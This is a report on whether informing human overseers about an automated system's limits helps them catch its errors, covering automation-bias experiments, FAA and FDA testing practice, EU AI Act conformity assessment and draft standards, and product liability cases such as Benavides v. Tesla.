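The fuller display made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Total accuracy rose only because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If people had behaved the same way with a system that was right less than about 47 per cent of the time, the fuller display would have lowered their accuracy. It was already worse for an overseer whose job is to catch errors, because participants missed 65 per cent of the system's errors with it and 56 per cent without it.

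Misleading AI explanations seem to harm medical diagnosis more than correct ones help it. Solan (2026), in *Study*, describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the diagnostic accuracy of junior medical students. Correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

Regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the harm from model errors. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone, for nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Compared with no AI, a normal model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations,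 the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over the biased model alone could have been due to chance.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Doctors know that bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, but to act on this they also had to notice the highlighted area, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, disregard it, and make their own diagnosis.

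Explanations may also add little when the output is already useful. In the study reported in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions and 88.5 per cent when the AI also highlighted the image areas behind its prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

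Some kinds of explanation look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues found that citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which people relied less on wrong predictions when they saw reasons the AI might be mistaken than when they saw ordinary explanations supporting its answer.

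### Confidence signals

Unlike a general warning, a signal of the system's confidence in each case could show an overseer where to look. For another group in their experiment, Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which the language model had given a low probability, using strong red below about 37 per cent and pink between about 37 and 61 per cent.

On the logic questions, people with the highlighting rejected 62 per cent of wrong advice, up from 44 per cent. But they followed only 52 per cent of correct advice, down from 66 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance. Their confidence also rose more when they had judged the advice wrongly than when they had judged it correctly.

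The signal may have been poor. A model can be unsure whether to write "large" or "big" yet certain of its conclusion, or sure of every word in a false sentence. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study with a better signal, in which a language model's explanations reflected its internal confidence in the answer. This narrowed the gap between how confident users were and how accurate the model was.

Even an accurate confidence score leaves some errors unmarked. If a scan-reading tool accurately reports 99 per cent confidence in its reading of each of 900 sharp scans, about nine of those readings will still be wrong.

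### Training, and practice with real failures

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

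Doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and the other doctors scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial shows that doctors with 20 hours of training can still be misled by flawed AI help. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had taken it and untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also compared flawed AI help only with good AI help, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 doctors, all of whom were also trained before it began.

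In a small 2008 study, the psychologists Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully after experiencing its failures than after only being told about them. The 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process while the aid diagnosed faults. Some met wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had met wrong diagnoses later checked the aid more thoroughly, but their checks were still incomplete, and some could still follow a wrong diagnosis.

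Later work suggests that experience alone is not enough. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, published in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it. People can learn from a failure only if they find out about it. The professionals in the Commission's study complained that nobody told them how their own decisions or the AI's had turned out, and many overseers have the same problem. A case officer who wrongly refuses a benefit claim on an algorithm's advice may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals.

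### Why informed people still miss errors

In a 2012 paper, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch distinguished three ways people come to follow a system's wrong recommendation. Some don't check all the information that would reveal the error. Some see that the information contradicts the recommendation but explain it away. Others look at the right display but don't take in what it shows. More disclosure might help people who don't know where to look, but it helps much less when people look and don't notice the error.

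People tend to pay less attention to a system that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that shows how quickly this can happen. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
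|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would accept from a real product.

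These experiments often have high error rates because researchers need enough errors to measure. In practice, failures may be so rare that staying alert for them is much harder. If a tool is wrong once in 10,000 scans and a radiologist reads 50 scans a day, she will see about one error every 200 working days. A participant who sees three errors in six cases has much more reason to be suspicious. Experiments may therefore underestimate how often overseers miss errors at work, but overseers at work also have more at stake than volunteers do.

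Checking also takes time. If a case officer handles 200 files a day and needs two minutes to check each recommendation, checking alone takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. She will have to skip most of the checks, however well she understands the system's limits. Sometimes people have only seconds, as the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did.

Finally, some users can't judge an output without the system's help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with incorrect AI outputs, and that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the members of the public 75.5 per cent. When the AI also gave its reasoning, the two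 groups did not differ significantly.

### When caution costs more than it saves

Overseers can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 US doctors access to a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these doctors scored 76 per cent on written cases, against 74 per cent for those without the model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so it could have improved the doctors' diagnoses much more than it did.

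A measure that makes people more sceptical can make this worse. The table shows how often people would have chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, calculated from the rates that Bo and colleagues measured on the logic questions when participants disagreed with the advice. The advice in the study was right about half the time. The last column assumes that people would behave the same way if the advice were right in 90 per cent of disagreements.

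| | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right choices if half the advice is correct | Right choices if 90% of the advice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |

When advice is usually right, the highlighting would leave people worse off than no intervention, although a researcher who looked only at rejected errors would prefer it. The last column is only a rough guide, because people would probably adjust to better advice, but it shows why an experiment has to report total accuracy as well as over-reliance.

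Total accuracy can mislead too, because it treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed haemorrhage does as much harm as 50 unnecessary second readings, a hospital may reasonably accept a warning that causes 20 extra readings for each haemorrhage it catches. A bank that rejects good loan applicants because its staff distrust a sound model can't use the same argument. Evaluators need to decide how much each kind of error matters before they assess a warning.

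### What disclosure can still do

These experiments don't show that overseers would do equally well without the information. A doctor can't allow for a weakness she has never heard of. Most of the studies also tested a sentence or a short course, much less than the detailed performance data that the AI Act and device law require. People do sometimes catch errors. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine mention UK child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

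Vignette studies may also exaggerate how readily professionals copy a machine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who worked with and without a chatbot's assessments in real consultations. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly, so the doctors apparently weren't just adopting what the chatbot wrote. The comparison doesn't show how they would have reacted to a serious error.

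Information about a system's limits improved decisions most clearly when it appeared with the case it applied to and users could work out the right answer themselves, as they could with Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions. Easy ways to check an answer, such as a link to a source, also seem to help. Most of these conditions depend on screen design and the overseer's skill and time, so a manufacturer that improves only its manual will leave much unchanged.

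Disclosure can also work through people who never look at an individual case but choose which system their organisation uses. In the Commission's study, participants who knew that their program discriminated could only follow or override it in each of 12 decisions. A head of recruitment with the same information could have avoided the bias against women by buying the fair program. Its hiring predictions were somewhat less accurate, at 84.5 per cent compared with 91.3 per cent for the discriminatory program.

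A hospital that learns a tool does poorly on blurred scans could also use it only with its newer scanners, or schedule a second radiologist for the ward where most of the blurred scans come from. Neither measure requires anyone to remember a warning during a night shift. To measure how disclosure affects such decisions, researchers would have to compare what organisations buy, how they staff the work and where they use their systems, with and without the information.

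## How can a regulator check that overseers are in a position to know?

An inspector can't observe what an overseer knows, and can't run a controlled experiment on every product before it goes on sale. Regulators therefore rely on indirect evidence. For the scan-reading tool, this could take four forms, from weakest to strongest:

- a manual that mentions the tool's trouble with blurred scans;
- an expert's judgement that radiologists could follow the manual;
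- a test in which typical radiologists use the tool and handle blurred scans correctly;
- hospital records showing that radiologists catch the tool's misses in ordinary work.

Auditors like documents because they are quick to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a hypothetical checklist based on Article 14 of the AI Act. One item is whether the system has a stop button, which an auditor can check by looking. Another is whether the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs". An auditor could tick that box after seeing one slide from a training course, even if the overseer had paid no attention to it. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the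 best available option.

An expert reviewer can spot a confusing sentence or a missing figure, but she already knows what the manual is meant to explain. A specialist who reads that accuracy falls "at low spatial resolution" immediately thinks of blurry images, while a case officer who reads a similar phrase about her own system may not connect it with any of the files she handles.

### What the FAA accepts as proof

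In aviation, a means of compliance is the analysis, evaluation or test an applicant uses to show that a design meets a requirement. The FAA's circular on section 25.1302 describes five means of compliance.

| Means of compliance | What the applicant provides | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with a system already approved | A cursor control identical to one in an existing aeroplane | Features approved on separate aeroplanes may clash on one flight deck |
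| Design description | Drawings, a description of the layout, or the design philosophy | A new alert that follows the existing approach to alerts | Usually needs confirmation by other means |
| Calculation or analysis | A report, without pilots using the equipment | Whether pilots have a clear view through the windows | The FAA may ask for proof that the method is valid |
| Evaluation | A report on trials in a mock-up, laboratory, simulator or aircraft | Whether pilots between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach the controls | The equipment may differ from the final design, and FAA officials are generally absent |
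| Test | A report on trials of equipment that matches the final design, with an FAA official present | Whether displays show reflections in a darkened flight deck | Flight tests can include only what is safe to try |

The applicant proposes one or more means of compliance for each feature, and the FAA has to agree. No formula determines which means suits which feature. The FAA expects more rigorous evidence for features that are novel, complex or closely integrated with other systems. A feature counts as novel if, for example, it requires new procedures or changes the pilots' tasks. A knob that does different things in different modes is complex. The FAA will probably examine a new but simple feature less closely than one that is both new and complex.

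The applicant makes the initial classification and judges complexity from the pilots' point of view. This could understate the importance of a function that runs in the background, as Boeing described MCAS, because pilots have nothing to operate or read until it fails. Classifying such a function by what the crew would face if it failed would avoid the problem.

In its guidance on the matching European rule, EASA now considers it often inappropriate to accept features known to contribute to pilot error on the grounds that training or procedures will compensate. Authorities sometimes accepted such features for that reason in the past.

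### How typical are the test pilots?

The FAA's circular leaves the choice of participants and their prior training to each project. For both evaluations and tests, it lists the participants as "applicant and possibly the FAA". A manufacturer could therefore use its own test pilots, who may have worked on the system for years and are used to diagnosing faults, advantages that an airline pilot at the end of a night flight lacks.

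The test method that the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities agreed on is better in this respect because it calls for a range of crews, although as few as three can be enough.

The FAA regards flight tests as the most realistic setting, but it would be too dangerous to force an airliner's nose down just after takeoff to find out whether an average crew recovers. Manufacturers have to study the most dangerous failures in simulators, where the crew knows its life isn't at risk.

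### The human factors validation test

Device regulators put more emphasis on ordinary users. In the US, manufacturers follow FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), which revises guidance from 2016. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the revision did not change the central framework. Elsewhere, many regulators accept the international standard IEC 62366-1, which Emergo by UL (2023) calls a general blueprint for human factors work.

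Testing centres on critical tasks. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, define a critical task as one that could cause serious harm to the patient or user if someone performed it wrongly or not at all. In its 2016 text, the FDA set out how a manufacturer should test these tasks:

1. Recruit people who represent the actual users, with at least 15 from each distinct group. Nurses and patients using the same pump at home would be two groups. The manufacturer's own employees should not take part, except in rare cases.
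2. Give them the training that real users would get, or none if real users would get none. Then let some time pass, from an hour to a day or more, because people forget.
3. Have them perform every critical task with the final design in realistic conditions, such as dim light or competing alarms. The manual is available if it would be in practice, but nobody tells them to read it.
4. Record errors, close calls and signs of confusion.
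5. Ask open, neutral questions to find out what they understood and why any errors happened.

The FDA calls some of those questions knowledge tasks. They check whether people know things that a tester can't observe them using, such as a warning never to operate a device in an oxygen-rich room. A tester could ask a radiologist when the scan-reading tool is less reliable. Her answer would show whether she understood the limitation, and an auditor can't learn whether she did from the manual.

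If participants make errors on critical tasks, the FDA also requires the manufacturer to provide data showing that its fix works, even if the fix is a clearer manual or more training. Article 14 of the AI Act does not expressly require such evidence.

People can understand a warning and still not follow it. In one of the FDA's examples, several participants testing a blood glucose meter didn't disinfect the skin before pricking it, even though they had read the warning and understood the risk of infection. One explanation was "that's just not how I do it". The FDA considers further design changes unlikely to reduce this risk.

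Whether such a test covers oversight depends on which tasks the manufacturer's own risk analysis identifies as critical. If one of them is "recognise a bleed that the tool has missed", the test must show participants some wrong results. If the only task is "open the scan and view the result", every participant could succeed without noticing an error. FDA reviewers can question the manufacturer's risk analysis.

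### What can 15 users show?

If each user has a probability p of failing, and users fail independently, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A perfect result becomes implausible, at 95 per cent confidence, once that chance falls below 5 per cent. The highest failure rate still compatible with no failures is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 15 users this is about 18 per cent. The table gives other values, including those for small groups of flight crews.

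| Users or crews tested, none of whom fail | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 14% |
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 15 | 18% | 54% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 100% |

A manufacturer would need to test about 300 users without a single failure to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. If one user in 20 makes a dangerous mistake, a test with 15 people has little more than an even chance of revealing it.

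The FDA replies that these tests are meant to find the part of the design that leads people into error. They don't estimate failure rates and have no numerical pass mark. In a hypothetical example, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Interviews show that the on-screen options confused all three, as well as two others who avoided the mistake. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and would have gained little from knowing the old one's exact failure rate. In a new test, nobody makes the error.

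The FDA bases its sample size of 15 partly on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people tested a piece of software. Random groups of 15 found 97 per cent of its known problems on average, and every group found at least 90 per cent. The agency accepts that real users differ too much for any formula to give a correct sample size. *What is an appropriate sample size?*, a chapter on usability testing, notes that other regulators, which rely on IEC 62366, specify no number.

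Faulkner's percentages cover only problems that somebody had found. A problem that affects one user in 100 would probably not have affected any of the 60 people, so it would not have counted as missed.

The FDA's argument works well for a confusing screen, because a few confused people are enough to reveal the flaw and its cause. It is weaker for oversight, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong result may have a clear screen but not be looking hard enough after months in which the tool was right. Interviews can't uncover a design flaw if the cause is inattention, and a participant who knows that someone is observing her for an hour is unlikely to be inattentive. The regulator needs to know how often overseers make this kind of error.

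### Products that need no new test

Only some devices need a validation test before sale. In May 2026 the FDA published final guidance, announced in the Federal Register (2026), which it began to apply on 1 August. Manufacturers use a flowchart to work out what to submit. If a change to an existing device doesn't affect its interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling, a short summary is enough. If it affects any of these, the manufacturer considers whether the change affects any critical tasks, and then whether the risk justifies new test data.

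In one of Fiala and Maiorana's examples, a drug pump needs a new test because a colour touch screen has replaced its monochrome one. In another, using a new blood lancet involves critical tasks, but the lancet doesn't need a new test because it is simple and resembles products that have been on sale for years. The FDA's reasoning here is close to that of a similarity statement in aviation.

In another example, the manufacturer of software that detects gut lesions changes the algorithm's ability to detect them but not the interface, so it need not submit new human factors data. This is reasonable for judging whether doctors can operate the software, but an update can also make their knowledge of where it tends to fail out of date. The FDA would still review the algorithm's accuracy, and a change to the labelling would send the manufacturer further along the flowchart. That leaves a gap when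 an update changes the pattern of errors but not the labelling.

### Who checks under the AI Act?

Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most systems in Annex III, such as those for recruitment or benefit claims, the provider does this itself, following the procedure in Annex VI. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. None of these steps requires anyone to watch an overseer use the system.

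A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such assessments. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need a notified body, as the European Union confirmed in its 2026 amendments. A provider of a biometric system can still choose to assess itself if it follows all the relevant harmonised standards. A notified body can demand further tests, and must run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's.

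For AI in products covered by Annex I, the assessment follows the law on that product. The scan-reading tool would therefore go to a notified body if device law requires one. The 2026 amendments clarify that a manufacturer keeps any right under product law to rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessment.

So nobody outside the provider has to confirm, before the case officer's software is sold, that she could understand its limits. An authority may investigate later, but it would start with documents the provider wrote.

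### What the draft standards cover

Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could make self-assessment more demanding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each one against the Act before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's request covers Articles 9 to 15, which include the requirements on transparency and human oversight.

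By late 2026 only the quality-management standard, EN 18286, had reached that point. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it especially to Article 17. A company can follow the standard fully, with an orderly process for writing instructions, and still produce instructions that no overseer understands.

The standards that matter most for overseers were still drafts. An earlier plan, which the Serbian standards body ISS lists, put logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, but transparency and oversight now have separate parts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency draft as containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for all sectors. A standard for both hospitals and banks can hardly specify which users should try out the instructions,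 or what they should be able to do afterwards.

The German standards body published the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records. Its contents list includes several matters that Article 14 leaves vague:

- how quickly an overseer would have to react;
- what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible;
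- overload and conflicting demands on the overseer;
- limits on the risk that a provider may leave for deployers to handle;
- awareness of automation bias, and testing for it.

The clause headed "Testing for automation bias" takes up less than a page. A clause with that title could require providers to measure how often typical overseers accept wrong outputs, or only to document that they had considered the question. If the final standard requires measurement, providers that want the presumption of conformity will have to do it. If it requires only documentation, the presumption will make it harder for an authority to argue that Article 14 requires more.

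Before the Annex III duties start in December 2027, the standards bodies still have to deal with the comments and publish a final version, and the Commission has to review it. International bodies have separately drafted ISO/IEC 42105, which DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists as open for comment until February 2026. Following international guidance alone would not give a provider the presumption of conformity.

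### Inserting known errors

The most direct check is to give overseers some outputs that are known to be wrong and count how many they catch. Langer and colleagues describe similar studies, in which researchers record whether overseers monitoring a system for a set period detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

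Inserting known errors makes it practical to measure how often overseers catch a tool's mistakes when real mistakes are rare. If a tool is wrong once in 10,000 scans, a hospital group would have to process two million scans to encounter 200 real errors, many of which it would not recognise. If it instead inserts one known error in every 500 scans, 20 radiologists who each read 50 scans a day will together see 200 inserted errors in 100 working days. If they catch 140, the catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 63 to 76 per cent. The interval would be somewhat wider if a few radiologists accounted for most of the misses.

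The testers also have to count how often overseers reject correct outputs. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, an overseer who catches 70 per cent of them but rejects 5 per cent of the correct outputs would make 70 useful corrections and 495 harmful ones.

These tests have several weaknesses:

- **Safety.** A planted error must never reach a real patient or claimant. For scans, a hospital could use old cases with known outcomes and reveal the insertion as soon as the radiologist signs her report.
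- **Realism.** Overseers who meet an error every two weeks will probably be more alert than those who meet one a year, so the measured catch rate may be too high. If the hospital keeps inserting errors permanently, the extra alertness becomes a benefit.
- **Choice of errors.** Testers can insert only the kinds of failure they know about. A provider that picks its own could choose obvious ones, so an independent body should select them.
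- **Disputed answers.** A missed bleed is clearly an error. Whether a shortlist of job applicants is unfair may depend on which definition of fairness the tester uses, and Langer and colleagues point out that a system can't satisfy all of them at once.

The main objection to such studies is their cost. Langer and colleagues note that the studies need people trained in experimental methods, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the studies after software updates or staff changes. Small companies would find them hardest to run. As a compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest that auditors start with a checklist and add an experiment if the results are unclear.

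That compromise is flawed because the checklist items that are easiest to verify are also the least informative. An employer can nearly always show that it has told staff about automation bias, so that item would rarely trigger an experiment. It would be better to require experiments based on the stakes and the overseer's role. A provider that relies on humans to catch dangerous errors should have to measure whether they do, while one whose system causes little harm when it fails could rely on documents.

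A regulator would also have to decide what catch rate is good enough, and the AI Act sets no minimum. Aviation authorities limit the probability of equipment failures, but not how often a crew may overlook one. A rule could avoid a universal threshold by requiring providers to publish the measured rate and use it in their risk assessment. A provider that had assumed radiologists catch every miss would then have to use the measured 70 per cent instead.

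### Monitoring in service

Even a good test before sale ends before overseers are used to the system. The performance data that providers must collect under Article 72 of the AI Act could fill that gap. The Act originally let the Commission impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 amendments removed that power to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, which could encourage providers to collect data on overseers as well as on the software.

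How often overseers override the system is the easiest figure to collect, but it can mislead. If a batch of 10,000 outputs contains 300 errors, 300 overrides would look ideal. But if only 100 of those overrides fall on actual errors, overseers have missed 200 errors and overridden 200 correct outputs. To detect this, somebody has to establish the right answer for at least a random sample of cases, including those the overseers accepted. A hospital could have a second radiologist re-read 200 accepted scans each month. That sample would be far too small for rare errors, and the hospital would learn more by inserting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch.

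Monitoring begins only once people are exposed to the risk, so it can't replace a test before sale. It is most useful for checking whether the test's results still hold after a year of routine use.

The table shows what evidence each body of rules accepts for each of the five steps, from whether the information exists to whether the overseer uses it when making a decision. The AI Act entries describe the position once the Act's high-risk duties apply.

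| Step | EU AI Act | Aviation | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information exists | Technical documentation, which the provider checks itself in most Annex III cases | Safety assessments and analyses, which the authority can review | Risk analysis and performance data; the FDA or a notified body reviews them for many devices |
| Somebody delivers it to the overseer | Instructions for use, addressed to the deployer | Displays and alerts in the aeroplane, plus the flight manual | Labelling supplied with the device |
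| It is understandable | The provider's own assessment; the transparency standard is still a draft | Design descriptions, and evaluations with pilots | Users' performance with the final labelling available |
| The overseer understands it | The deployer's choice of competent, trained staff, with no set test | Pilots' training and checks under separate rules | Knowledge questions put to test participants, not to each later user |
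| She can use it at the moment of decision | Documents on the oversight measures; the draft oversight standard has a clause on testing for automation bias | Simulator and flight tests, often with only a few crews | Simulated use, with at least 15 people per user group in the US and no fixed number under IEC 62366-1 |

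## Does informing overseers move the blame to them?

After an accident, the maker of an automated system can cite its manual as evidence that it disclosed the system's limits. The manual can also be evidence that the overseer should have known what might go wrong. If the scan-reading tool misses a bleed on a blurred scan, its maker can point to the page about blur and argue that the radiologist ignored it. Because the FAA had already issued its directive on the 737 MAX, investigators of the Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crash could compare the crew's actions with a published description of the failure.

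How much blame moves depends partly on product liability law, which determines when a maker must compensate people its product injures. It also depends on what the overseer could have done with the information.

### When the user never read the warning

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. In Florida, a product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning. A person who sues for failure to warn under strict liability doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but must show that the warning was inadequate and that this caused the injury.

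Two further rules let makers defend themselves with facts about the overseer. A maker has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. And if the user never read the warning, its poor wording normally can't have caused the injury.

*Benavides v. Tesla* applied these rules to a driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

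Tesla asked the judge to reject the claims without a trial. It had a strong argument on the warnings. The manual had several pages of them, including one that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, "with a fully attentive driver". McGee had never read it. He also admitted knowing that the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to watch for stop signs.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) still left the warning claim to a jury. Tesla had described the danger as driving without paying attention, which every driver knows about, but the judge described it as relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, so a jury could find that he did not know of that danger.

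The messages on the car's display did not settle the matter either. They told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention injury or death. Florida courts treat such a message as an instruction rather than a warning, because a warning has to make clear the possible consequences of disobeying it.

That left the manual, which McGee had not read. This would normally have ended this part of the claim, but there is an exception if the maker's own choices kept the user from reading it. The plaintiffs' expert testified that the electronic manual was hard to access through the car's touchscreen. The judge held that a jury should decide whether Tesla was at fault for that.

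Most of what McGee needed to know in those last seconds was not in the manual. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but sounded no alert. A message that cruise control would not brake had appeared about 66 seconds before the crash, and one that Autopilot had shut down appeared 1.65 seconds before it. An expert for the plaintiffs said that an audible alert when the car detected the obstacles would have given McGee time to avoid the crash or at least slow down. Tesla replied that it had designed its collision warning for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary vehicle.

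In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It set compensation at $129 million, including about $43 million for Tesla to pay, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had already settled with the victims.

The verdict is weak evidence about Tesla's warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interprets it as accepting criticisms that Autopilot's design allowed drivers to use it on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive. After the trial, Tesla argued again that it had no duty to warn, that it had warned extensively, and that no failure to warn had caused the crash. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July, according to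 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn it or at least reduce the punitive damages.

It probably mattered that the victims were bystanders. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

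### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

The learned-intermediary doctrine lets the maker of a prescription drug or device give an adequate warning to the doctor instead of the patient, because patients rarely see the manual. The Florida Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Felix v. Hoffmann-LaRoche* (1989), a case about an acne drug that can cause birth defects. The prescribing doctor already knew of that risk, so the court held that any weakness in the warning could not have caused the harm.

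The doctrine suits a drug like that one because the warning describes a condition the doctor can check before prescribing the drug. She can find out whether the patient is or might become pregnant, and can choose another treatment.

The doctrine suits the scan-reading tool less well. A radiologist who knows the tool is unreliable on blurred scans can decide not to use it on them, but no warning tells her which sharp scans contain a bleed that the tool has missed. If a court treated her general awareness that the tool makes mistakes as knowledge of the danger, the maker would defeat the warning claim even for errors she could not recognise. Courts have not settled how far the doctrine extends to diagnostic AI.

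The doctrine defeats only claims about warnings. A patient may still argue that the product's design was defective, or sue the doctor for negligence. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the doctor, because the hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot. Applying the same reasoning to AI tools would help, because a hospital that knows a tool's limits can change who uses it and how much time they have.

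### Can a warning excuse an unsafe design in the EU?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the rules it replaces continue to apply to earlier ones.

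Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the labelling, the instructions and the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The article does not state whether a good warning can make up for a bad design, but under recital 31, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe" (Council of the European Union, 2024). Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances; the recital's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. Recitals do not bind courts by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

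The word "otherwise" means that warnings still have some value. Nobody is entitled to expect a diagnostic tool to find every bleed, so missing a few does not make it defective. A clear warning about blurred scans may help make such a tool acceptably safe, because hospitals can plan around the limitation. But if the public is entitled to expect the tool to reject scans that are too blurred to read, a manufacturer that left out this check could not rely on a warning in the manual instead.

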